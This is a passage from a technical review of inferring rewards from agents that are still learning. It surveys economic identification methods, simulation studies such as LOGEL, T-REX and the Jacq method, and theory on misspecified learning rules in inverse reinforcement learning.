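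Zhu and colleagues gave their algorithm the times of the changes, which they acknowledge an observer may not know in practice. In this game, the reward moves exactly when the snake reaches it, so an observer who knows the times can infer each reward location almost directly from the snake's position. The result shows that the method can handle conflicting goals after someone has done the hard part, which is separating them.

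When the times are unknown, they suggest methods that detect change points in a record. These methods look for sudden changes in behavior, but learning also produces them. A detector could flag the moment a learner discovers the penalty for entering the mud, just as it would flag a new reward.

### How economists separate beliefs from preferences

To tell learning from changing values, an observer needs a model that represents what the agent believes separately from what it wants. Carroll and colleagues' formal model combines the two in a *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's reward depends on this state, which can change over time, partly through the actions of an AI system. Carroll and colleagues study which of a person's successive rewards an AI system should serve, and they assume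 those rewards are given.

Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward at a given moment as whatever the best available inference method would produce if applied then. If that method attributes the effects of ignorance to preferences, a person's reward will appear to change as they learn. They give the example of a method that infers that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. They agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward, but expect that completely separating the two will be very hard.

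Economists have worked on this problem with *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few actions and takes the future into account. The choices look random to an observer because the observer can't see everything that matters to the person. Under standard assumptions about these unobserved factors, the choice probabilities have the same formula as those of a soft-optimal expert.

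The unknowns are the person's reward, their discount factor and their *subjective beliefs*, meaning the transition probabilities as the person imagines them. Rawat and Rust count $1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$ unknowns, against only $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers in the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 431 unknowns and 30 numbers. (Beliefs about each move must sum to one, which removes 40 unknowns but hardly changes the picture.)

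The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from data on what follows each action. But this assumption excludes anyone still learning where their actions lead. Suppose a learner goes left from the floor because it wrongly believes that the door is on that side. An observer who assumes rational expectations will infer that the learner likes the mud. When the learner finds the door, the observer will infer that the learner's tastes have changed. Rawat and Rust point out that methods working directly from observed transitions, without a model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

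Even an observer who knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor has to account for shaping. Economists often assume they know the reward for one *anchor action* in each state, which fixes exactly the $|S|$ numbers that shaping leaves free. For example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting the series to zero in a study of people who read serialized fiction. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the behavior perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new conditions may be too.

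An observer who knows the reward can instead work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By restricting the form the beliefs could take, they could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances of winning. They attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This works well in tennis because few people would dispute what the server wants.

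Some economists make a weaker assumption than a known reward. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by An, Hu and Xiao on problems with a fixed last period. They assume that the person's payoffs and the transition probabilities stay the same over time, which lets them infer subjective beliefs without assuming rational expectations. This rules out changing values, which an observer of a learner would want to test for.

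The same survey describes a model by Aguirregabiria and Magesan that lets both payoffs and beliefs change freely over time. They rely on an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects what a firm should expect its rival to do but not the firm's own payoff. If the firm's response to this variable doesn't fit what the rival actually does, the firm's beliefs are biased. They applied the test to the number of stores that McDonald's and Burger King opened in the United Kingdom, and found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. When they assumed unbiased beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition. Of the economic methods described here, this one comes closest to what an observer of a learner needs, because neither values nor beliefs have to stay fixed. But the observer has to find a suitable variable and justify assuming that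 it doesn't affect payoffs.

A related approach studies people who choose how much information to gather when gathering it takes effort, which economists call *rational inattention*. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that an observer can identify some components of such a person's utility even if the person's beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. Without knowing the person's initial beliefs, the observer can recover only certain features of the remaining component. If the observer can identify the whole utility, they can also recover the initial beliefs from the person's choices. These results are for a simplified case with no unobserved differences between people.

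Most of these models assume that people choose well given what they believe. Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on telling whether someone chooses badly because of wrong beliefs or because they can't find the best action. Both problems can affect a learner at once. In the two squares, the learner may not yet know how bad the mud is, and may also fail to work out the best route from what it does know.

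## Simulation: recovering known rewards from artificial learners

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the reward and can check the observer's answer against it. In the usual test, the experimenter trains an artificial learner on a known reward and records its behavior as it improves. The observer infers a reward from this record without being shown the true one. The experimenter then trains a fresh agent on the inferred reward and scores that agent on the true one.

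The score is more useful than a direct comparison of the two rewards, because shaping can make rewards with the same optimal policy look very different. But a good score doesn't show that the inferred reward would still work in a changed environment. An agent that copied the learner's last policy would also score about as well as the learner, so matching the learner's score is weak evidence that the reward was recovered.

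### When the observer knows the policies

Jacq and colleagues first tested their inversion theorem on a small grid with deterministic moves, a discount factor of 0.96 and a temperature of 0.3. The learner started by moving at random and made one soft policy improvement. The observer knew both policies exactly. These are the returns on the true reward, including the bonus for randomness:

| Agent | Return |
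|---|---|
| Learner, first policy | −19.7 |
| Learner, second policy | 0.72 |
| Fresh agent trained on the recovered reward | 5.68 |
| Best possible | 5.68 |

The fresh agent fell short of the best possible return by about $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error. Jacq and colleagues also looked for a reward that depends only on the state and recovered the true one up to a small constant.

The observer far outperformed the learner, whose observed policies never had a return above 0.72. But the learner followed exactly the rule that the observer inverted, so the test mainly confirms that the algebra and code are correct.

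Ramponi and colleagues added sampling error in a similar test of LOGEL. Their grid had five regions with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and LOGEL used one feature for each region. The learner followed the policy gradient, as LOGEL assumes. The observer knew the learner's policy parameters but had to estimate the Jacobians from episodes. With enough episodes per policy, the observer recovered the reward weights from a single learning step, but it needed several steps with only five 20-move episodes per policy.

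This grid favors the method in one respect, because its true weights average −0.4, which is close to zero. Every square belongs to exactly one region, so adding the same number to all five weights adds a constant to every policy's return and leaves the learner's steps unchanged. An observer who settled on weights that average zero would be wrong by only 0.4 per region. If 100 were added to each true weight, making them 97, 99, 95, 107 and 100, the learner would take the same steps, but the same observer would be wrong by almost 100 per region.

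### From recorded behavior to one reward

An observer who has only batches of episodes needs more than the theorem. The practical algorithm of Jacq and colleagues has four stages:

1. Clone each policy from its batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the KL divergence between each policy and the next.
3. Choose a starting point for the reward by imitating the last batch.
4. Fit one reward to all the improvements, with a separate shaping function for each.

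In the second stage, the observer computes $\ln(\hat\pi_k/\hat\pi_{k+1})$ for every move in batch $k$ and fits a function of the state, $\rho_k(s)$, to these numbers by least squares. The fitted value in each state is the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence because the moves come from the earlier policy. For example, the learner in the two squares of floor and mud went from choosing at random in the mud to going right 91% of the time. The log ratio is −0.60 for a move to the right and 1.70 for a move to the left, and the average is 0.55 because the learner made both moves equally often at first.

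The observer then computes a target for each observed move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\bar r_k(s,a,s') = \alpha\ln\hat\pi_{k+1}(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\,\rho_k(s')$$

This is the theorem's formula, with the observed next state in place of an average over transition probabilities. The observer therefore no longer needs to know those probabilities. In the last stage, it looks for a common reward $r$ and shaping functions $f_k$ that minimize

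$$\sum_k\sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big(\bar r_k(s,a,s') - r(s,a) - f_k(s) + \gamma f_k(s')\Big)^2$$

In large environments, this minimization alone tended to get stuck at rewards that didn't generalize to new states. Jacq and colleagues therefore added the third stage, which sets the reward to the logarithm of a policy fitted to the last batch. In their robot simulations, they spent 3,000 optimization steps fitting that policy and 1,000 fitting the improvements.

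### Did the observer surpass the learner?

Jacq and colleagues ran the full algorithm on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a robot arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and robots that move on one leg (Hopper), two legs (HalfCheetah) or four (Ant). The learner used proximal policy optimization, which doesn't make soft policy improvements, so the observer's model of the learner was approximate. The observer saw 2,048 moves from each selected policy.

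A score of 0 stands for the first policy the observer saw and 1 for the last. If the learner's return rose from 100 to 300 while the observer watched, a score of 1.5 would mean a return of 400.

| Task | Learner's updates shown | Observer's score | Scores of standard IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 | 1.01 and 1.15 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 | 0.80 and 1.12 |
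| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 | 0.99 |

The observer did better than the learner's last policy on three tasks. On Hopper, it did worse than the learner's first policy, by about as much as the learner had improved. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding, but they didn't test this.

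The comparison with standard IRL is not very informative. Jacq and colleagues took the standard IRL scores from other papers, whose methods imitated near-optimal experts. Such methods can hardly score much above 1, and Jacq and colleagues themselves say the difference is to be expected. They also acknowledge that they tended to stop their learner earlier than those papers did, so a score of 1 represents a different level of skill in each column.

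Early stopping also makes the learner easier to beat. The fresh agent trained for another 30 updates, or about two million moves, after the learner had stopped. A learner with access to the true reward would probably have kept improving over the same period. Jacq and colleagues don't compare the fresh agent with a learner that trained for as long, so the results show only that the observer surpassed a learner that hadn't finished training. That is still an achievement for an observer that never saw the true reward, provided the improvement came from what it had inferred.

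It isn't clear that it did. The reward and the fresh agent's policy both started as imitations of the learner's last behavior, and imitation alone can beat a noisy learner. In the two squares, for example, the learner still makes some bad moves after its first improvement. An agent whose reward was the logarithm of the learner's probabilities would learn to go right every time. It would get a higher return than the learner by dropping those bad moves, without using any information about how the learner had improved.

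Jacq and colleagues' results don't show how much the improvement steps added. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, could settle this. For example, they could have trained an agent on the starting reward, before fitting the improvements, and compared its score on Reacher with 1.54, but they report no such test.

When Ramponi and colleagues reran the method on Reacher and Hopper, they removed part of the head start by starting fresh agents from the learner's initial policy instead of a clone of its last one. The method failed on Hopper again but seems to have worked on Reacher, where they found only that LOGEL's reward led to slower learning. The success on Reacher therefore doesn't seem to depend on cloning the last policy, but it may still depend on how the reward was initialized, which they don't mention changing.

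### What hand-chosen features give away

LOGEL found a good reward on both Reacher and Hopper from the learner's updates 10 to 20. Ramponi and colleagues made its task easier by choosing its features by hand, whereas the method of Jacq and colleagues represented the reward with a neural network that took in the state and action.

On Hopper, LOGEL's two features were the distance the robot had just moved and the squared size of its action. The robot's task is to move forward, with a small penalty for effort, so these features are close to the terms of the true reward. Ignoring scale, the observer only had to find the signs of two weights and their ratio. On Reacher, LOGEL had 26 bell-shaped functions of the distance to the target, plus the size of the action. This left more to infer, but the features still limited the reward to distance and effort. LOGEL's success on Hopper, where the more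 flexible method failed, may therefore be due as much to the features as to the learning rule.

LOGEL was published at NeurIPS 2020, where a reviewer called its assumption of a linear reward one of the paper's biggest weaknesses and asked for at least one experiment with a nonlinear reward. The reviewer also doubted that an observer would usually have enough data to clone the learner's policies.

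Ramponi and colleagues also report a preliminary driving test, in which a simulated car learns to join a busier road at an intersection. They compared the normalized weights directly:

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

They describe the weights as quite similar, and LOGEL did identify crashes as by far the most important feature. But a driver's behavior depends on the trade-off between features. A crash counts as much as 587 time steps under the true weights but only 24 under the recovered ones, so an agent trained on the recovered weights could accept far more risk to save time. Training a new agent on them and scoring it on the true reward would have shown whether this affects its driving.

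### Pooling neighboring episodes

Sivakumar and colleagues represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't have to choose features. They still assume the learner takes gradient steps of a known size. Their test world is a 7 by 7 grid with a reward of 20 in the bottom right corner and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The learner starts in the top left corner and can move left, right or down. It trains for 5,000 episodes of 15 moves each.

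A single episode has 15 moves, too few to estimate how often the learner chooses each of three actions in 49 squares. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore pool 15 neighboring episodes into each bundle, which gives 225 moves per cloned policy, still fewer than five per square on average. The observer then fits the reward to the changes between the 333 cloned policies. It uses only the last layer of each cloned network, because different weights in the earlier layers can produce the same policy and would add noise.

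The error bound of Sivakumar and colleagues, which weighs scarce data against the mixing of different policies, doesn't help to choose a bundle size here. One of its terms is

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B$ is the number of episodes in a bundle and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the policy moves per episode. The experiment used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $B = 15$, which makes this term about $56{,}000\,\varepsilon$. The squared error that it bounds can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00002. At that pace, 5,000 episodes could change the probability of any action by at most 0.09, which is too little to learn the task from scratch. Sivakumar and colleagues in fact settled on 15 as a compromise, after seeing that the weights of the cloned networks changed faster from bundle to bundle when the bundles were larger.

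The method nevertheless worked. An agent trained on the recovered reward had an average return of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward, a difference well within the spread of the results. But by the end of the 5,000 episodes the learner had mastered the grid, so an observer could have matched it by copying its final policy.

The more informative test used only the first 50 bundles, or 750 episodes, and the inferred reward already began to show the shape of the true one. Sivakumar and colleagues present this result as a map of the grid and don't report the return of an agent trained on the inferred reward, so it's hard to say how useful such an early estimate would be.

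They also trained the reward network ten times and calculated a 95% interval for the reward in each square. The intervals were narrow in squares the learner often visited and widest in places it seldom went, like the bottom left corner, so even a learner's mistakes don't cover the grid evenly. The intervals reflect only the randomness in fitting the network. Watching a second learner on the same grid could change the estimates by more.

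### Assuming only that later is better

All these methods need a formula for the learner's updates. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, need only a ranking of episodes from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better episodes have higher totals. If two episodes have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model gives the second a probability of being better of

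$$\frac{\exp(R_2)}{\exp(R_1)+\exp(R_2)}$$

For total rewards of 2 and 3, the probability that the higher total ranks first is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the known ranking as probable as possible. A reward of zero everywhere would give each ranking a probability of 50%, so even one ranked pair is evidence against it. The method doesn't need the learner's actions, and it compares short segments of episodes to get more training examples from a few recordings.

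Brown and colleagues designed T-REX for rankings supplied by a person or by the true returns. They also tried ranking episodes by when the learner produced them, which assumes only that it tends to improve. Their learners were simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimization. They saved a copy of each learner after every five training steps and recorded one episode from each copy. They then formed overlapping sets of the worst episodes, with higher stages containing better ones. This table gives the average distance that fresh agents traveled:

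| Task and stage | Learner's best episode | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
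| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

With time order, the fresh agents did better in seven of the eight cases than the best episode the observer had seen, although the Ant 1 result varied too much between runs to be strong evidence. On HalfCheetah 1, they went about four times as far. Time order did roughly as well as the true ranking on HalfCheetah but worse on two of the three Hopper stages. The failure on Ant 2 isn't mainly due to time order, because the true ranking failed there too.

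These results are better evidence that learning reveals a reward than the scores of Jacq and colleagues, because the reward came from comparing episodes rather than from imitating the last ones. Brown and colleagues still helped the observer by using the true returns to choose which episodes to include, though not to order them, and by adding a standard penalty for effort to the inferred reward. That penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward, so the forward motion must have come from the reward T-REX inferred.

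When a learner temporarily gets worse, ranking its episodes by time puts some pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues scrambled the true ranking on Hopper 1 and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, or about 10 of the 66 pairs that 12 episodes produce. These errors were random, whereas in a long slump many of the wrong pairs would rank the same bad habits above better behavior.

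Time order also can't distinguish a goal from a side effect that grows along with it. The HalfCheetah learner first crawled and later tried to walk upright, so a reward for upright posture could explain part of the same ranking as a reward for speed. T-REX doesn't use a learning rule that could distinguish the two. In tests by Ramponi and colleagues, T-REX with time order did fairly well on Hopper, but worse than LOGEL, and failed on Reacher. They call the comparison unfair because T-REX wasn't designed for watching a learner, and LOGEL's hand-chosen features gave it a further advantage.

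*Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) treats early learning as a problem. Its learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs depend on the circumstances, and it gradually stops exploring. The observer discards an initial period and fits its model to the rest. T-REX depends on the early data that this method discards, because it compares the learner's early failures with its later successes.

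## What happens when the assumed learning rule is wrong

Even in simulations, the learner often follows a different rule from the one the observer assumes. An observer who assumes the wrong rule can conclude that the learner prefers its worst option to its best, even when the observer knows the learner's policies exactly.

### Two reversals

Suppose a learner chooses between two options, and its choices have no effect on later rounds. In one update, its probabilities move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3). An observer who assumes soft policy improvement infers the reward from the new probabilities alone, while one who assumes the proportional update infers it from the change. With a temperature and a step size of 1, they get:

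| Assumed rule | Calculation | Option 1's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Soft improvement | $\ln(0.7/0.3)$ | +0.85 |
| Proportional update | $\ln(0.7/0.8) - \ln(0.3/0.2)$ | −0.54 |

If the learner makes proportional updates, it is moving away from option 1 because option 2 is better. It still chooses option 1 most of the time only because it started with a strong habit, which the soft-improvement observer mistakes for a preference. Conversely, if the learner follows the soft-improvement rule, option 1 is better by 0.85, and the proportional observer mistakes the correction of an exaggerated preference for a dislike of option 1.

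More data on these two policies wouldn't help, because both observers already know them exactly, but a third policy would. The soft learner would stay at 70%, since it has nothing more to learn here after one improvement, while the proportional learner would drop to 58%.

In the second example, a plain policy-gradient learner has three options. Each option $i$ has a parameter $\theta_i$, and the learner chooses it with a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $\exp(\theta_i)$. A gradient step changes $\theta_i$ in proportion to

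$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the learner's current average reward, here 0.41. With a step size of 1:

| Option | True reward | Probability | Change in parameter | Change ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.246 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.230 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.59 |

Option 3 is the best, but the learner almost never tries it, so its parameter barely rises. Under the proportional update, the changes in the parameters would equal the rewards up to a constant, so an observer who assumes that rule ranks option 2 above option 3. An observer who assumes soft improvement ranks option 3 last, because the learner still chooses it only 1% of the time after the update. Only an observer who knows that the learner follows the gradient will divide each change by the option's probability, which gives the true rewards minus 0.41.

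A third policy hardly helps this time. To the proportional observer, the first update implies that option 2 is better than option 3 by 0.21 and better than option 1 by 0.48. The next update implies 0.22 and 0.49. If the observer had to estimate each policy from 1,000 choices, only about ten would be of option 3, so sampling error would hide such a small mismatch and the wrong reward would pass the check.

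### Simulated learners that break the assumed rule

Jacq and colleagues tested their method on learners that don't make soft improvements, using the same small grid as for their theorem. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement at a temperature of 0.7, although the true temperature was 0.3. It saw 1,000 moves after each update. The best possible score was 5.68, and the results are averages over ten runs:

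| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Soft value iteration and Q-learning both update action values, but soft value iteration uses the transition probabilities while Q-learning uses one experience at a time. Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms the learner whatever the learner's algorithm. But when the learner uses Q-learning, the observer's average is lower than the learner's, though by less than the spread of the results.

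The observer did as well when the agent learned by soft value iteration as when the agent used the assumed rule, but the observer also saw 20 updates instead of three. The random improvements were an easy test. Jacq and colleagues made them by picking policies at random points between uniformly random and optimal behavior. Every such policy ranks the actions in each state as the optimal policy does, so an observer that saw enough moves could find the best actions without any model of learning.

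None of these learners followed the policy gradient. Ramponi and colleagues tested four learners on their grid with five regions. One followed the policy gradient, and the others used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the reward weights from all four. The soft-improvement method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more learning steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

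Small learning steps may explain the failure. When a learner's policy barely changes, the two policies in the soft-improvement formula are almost the same, and the formula in effect reduces to ordinary IRL, which treats the beginner as an expert who has finished learning.

LOGEL's tolerance is harder to explain, because three of the four learners violated its assumption too. It had to estimate only five weights, and it could fit a different step size for each update, which may compensate for some of the difference between rules. Ramponi and colleagues also cite proofs that Q-learning and value iteration are closely connected to policy gradients, so these learners may not depart far from LOGEL's assumption.

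Sivakumar and colleagues tested a smaller error. Their observer knew the learning rule and the step size but not the shape of the learner's neural network, which had two layers and 16 hidden nodes. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of 57.5. These are the returns of agents trained on the inferred rewards:

| Network the observer used for cloning | Average return |
|---|---|
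| 2 layers, 16 hidden nodes (correct) | 57.8 |
| 2 layers, 8 hidden nodes | 57.9 |
| 2 layers, 24 hidden nodes | 57.9 |
| 2 layers, 32 hidden nodes | 46.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 hidden nodes | 52.2 |
| 5 layers, 16 hidden nodes | 54.9 |

When the observer assumed half or one and a half times the true number of nodes, the return didn't change, but assuming twice the true number reduced it by almost a fifth. Assuming five layers worked better than assuming three, so the error doesn't simply grow with the distance from the true shape. An observer who doesn't know the network has no obvious way to tell in advance which wrong shapes will do little harm.

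### How a wrong reward can get a good score

In most of these experiments, the score depends only on what the retrained agent does in one environment. Suppose the true rewards of three options are 0, 1 and 2, and the observer infers 1.9, 0 and 2. An agent trained on the inferred rewards chooses option 3 every time and gets a perfect score. If someone then removes option 3, the agent switches to option 1, which has the lowest true reward.

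A score that includes a bonus for randomness, like the one Jacq and colleagues use on their grid, can detect some of these errors, but not shaping. At their temperature of 0.3, an agent with the wrong rewards would choose option 1 about 42% of the time and lose a lot of reward.

An observer that assumes the wrong learning rule may still get a good score because the task is easy. On a grid with one large reward, any assumed rule that lets the observer roughly locate the goal will produce a reward that trains a competent agent. Retraining the agent after closing a route or removing the best option would be a harder test. The observer could also use the inferred reward to predict the learner's next policies.

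### Helping someone who is still learning

Assuming the wrong learning rule can also harm the learner if the observer acts on what it infers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* measures this harm in simulations where a robot helps a person choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, and neither the person nor the robot knows the probabilities. In each round, the person requests an option, the robot chooses one, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees the requests but not the payoffs.

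Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner:

- a *greedy* learner asks for the option with the best average so far, except for one random request in ten;
- a *win-stay, lose-shift* learner asks for the same option again after a payoff of 1 and switches at random after a 0;
- a Thompson sampler asks for each option with the probability that it is the best;
- an *upper-credible-limit* learner is a noisy version of the upper-confidence learner that researchers have used to model people;
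- a *Gittins* learner follows a rule that is optimal when later payoffs count for less.

They also simulated a *noisily optimal* person, who knows the payoff probabilities from the start and sometimes makes a random request. For each of the six, they trained a neural network to be the best possible assistant. They then paired every assistant with every person. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total payoff over 50 rounds:

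| Actual learner | Correct rule | Best wrong learning rule | Worst wrong learning rule | Assumed noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.11 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.66 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 2.51 | −1.19 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.71 | −0.28 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

On average over the five learners, the assistant with the correct rule raised the payoff by 1.64. Assistants that assumed a wrong learning rule lowered it by 0.24, and the one that assumed a noisily optimal person lowered it by 1.27. So it was usually better to assume the wrong kind of learning than none, in 16 of the 20 possible pairings. But in 11 of the 20, the learner would have been better off without any help. (The Gittins learner was so good that even the correct assistant only got in its way.)

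The noisily optimal assumption fails because a learner's mistakes aren't independent. If someone knows what they want and sometimes slips, the slips average out, and a robot that always picks the most frequent request will soon be right. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail forever with a learner who always asks for whichever option looks best so far. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.5 and another yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If the second option yields nothing on its first try, the learner stops asking for it. The robot then keeps choosing the known option, and neither of them discovers that the second option is better on average.

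Assistants that model the person's learning can prevent this. In a version where the assistant decides each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose, an assistant that modeled learning first tried every option to show the person how much reward each gave. It then let the person choose, and finally stuck with the person's favorite. The assistant trained to help a noisily optimal person skipped the first stage.

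The learning rule also determines what an observer can infer from a choice. A win-stay, lose-shift learner switches when its current option has just given a reward of 0, and it picks the next option at random. A switch to option 3 is therefore no evidence that it likes option 3, though an observer who assumes noisy optimality would infer a mild preference for it. An observer who knows the rule can reconstruct every reward from the learner's choices, and with the right assistant this crude learner did almost as well as the best unassisted one.

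Chan and colleagues measured this loss of information. They calculated the probability density that an observer assigns to the true payoff probabilities after seeing five choices, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no better than before watching. With the correct rule, the results ranged from 0.02 to 0.95. With the noisily optimal assumption, they ranged from −0.30 to 0.20. For three of the five learners they were below zero, which means the observer's estimate was worse than before watching.

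All the people in these experiments were simulated. A similar result holds for other kinds of error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a better one at the top is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann observer infers that the top reward can't be much better. A learner who hasn't yet discovered the top reward would mislead this observer in the same way.

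### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when a wrong model of behavior does no harm. Let $f$ be the observer's model, a function that turns a reward into behavior, and let $g$ be the function that the agent really follows. The agent has the reward $R^*$, and the observer looks for a reward $\hat R$ that explains its behavior under the assumed model:

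$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed model is *robust* if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and shifting reward among the possible outcomes of a move without changing the move's average reward.

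They then prove that the assumed model is robust only if the agent always behaves as the model would under some equivalent reward. An incorrect temperature meets this condition, because a learner with a temperature of 0.3 behaves just like one with a temperature of 0.7 whose rewards are all 2.3 times as large. This part of the error in Jacq and colleagues' experiment therefore did not affect the ranking of policies. A wrong exploration bonus also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies all the inferred payoff gaps by the same factor.

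Skalse and Abate had agents with one fixed policy in mind, but the result applies to anything that a reward determines. Given a starting policy and an exact learning rule, a reward determines a whole learning trajectory. In the first reversal, the proportional learner behaves like a soft learner with the reward

$$r(a) + \ln\pi_1(a)$$

and this is the reward that the soft-improvement observer infers. The added term is the old habit. It gives option 1 an extra 1.39, which turns the true −0.54 into 0.85. If the learner had started by choosing both options equally often, the term would be the same for both, and the wrong rule would do no harm.

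The habit also loses influence over time, because after $k$ proportional updates the observer infers $k$ times the true reward plus the original habit. In the example, the learner's choices of option 1 fall from 70% to 58% and then to 44%, when the soft-improvement observer gets the right sign. An observer who is unsure of the rule is therefore safer relying on late behavior than on early behavior, at least when choices don't affect later rounds.

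The theorem also requires that the agent never do anything impossible under the assumed model. A single policy rarely breaks this condition, since nearly every policy is soft-optimal for some reward. Three successive policies can break it, which reveals that the assumed learning rule is wrong, but the violation can be too small to notice, as with the policy-gradient learner with three options.

Observers can easily misjudge the rewards of fixed agents. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Skalse and Abate's finding that a Boltzmann model leads to the correct optimal policies only if the agent chooses optimal actions most often. A learner with a bad habit doesn't meet this condition until it has nearly overcome the habit.

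This theory gives a yes-or-no answer, though Skalse and Abate (2024) followed it with *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small bias in behavior, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, which they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

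A numerical example illustrates both results. Suppose a bias makes someone choose an action once in 10,000 times instead of once in 1,000. The probability falls by only 0.0009, but because the inferred reward depends on the logarithm of the probability, the reward drops by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, at a temperature of 1. For rarer actions the drop could be much larger. If every action has a probability of at least 10%, the same change in probability moves the inferred reward by less than 0.01.

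Inference is especially sensitive to a wrong learning rule when the learner takes small steps. Under the proportional rule, the observer multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by $\lambda$, which is large when the steps are small. If $\lambda = 100$ and forgetting shifts the learner's log-odds by 0.01 per update, the observer will attribute that shift to the payoffs and infer a payoff difference that is wrong by 1.

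### Fitting or averaging the rule

An observer who doesn't know the rule can try to infer it together with the reward. LOGEL already does this for the step sizes. A more ambitious observer could consider a whole family of rules, such as

$$\pi_2(a) \propto \pi_1(a)^k \exp\big(r(a)\big)$$

where $k$ measures the strength of habit. With $k = 0$ this is soft improvement, and with $k = 1$ it is the proportional update. A learner that gets a bonus for randomness and also pays a penalty for straying from its current policy falls in between.

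For two options, each update multiplies the log-odds by $k$ and adds option 1's advantage, $d$. In the first reversal the log-odds fell from 1.39 to 0.85, so $0.85 = 1.39k + d$. Any value of $k$ satisfies this equation for some $d$. At $k = 0.61$, for example, $d = 0$, so the learner has no preference and is only losing a habit. A third policy provides another equation. If the learner now chooses option 1 58% of the time, the only solution is $k = 1$ and $d = -0.54$. With 1,000 choices from each policy, the standard error of $k$ would be about 0.3, which is enough to tell the two rules apart.

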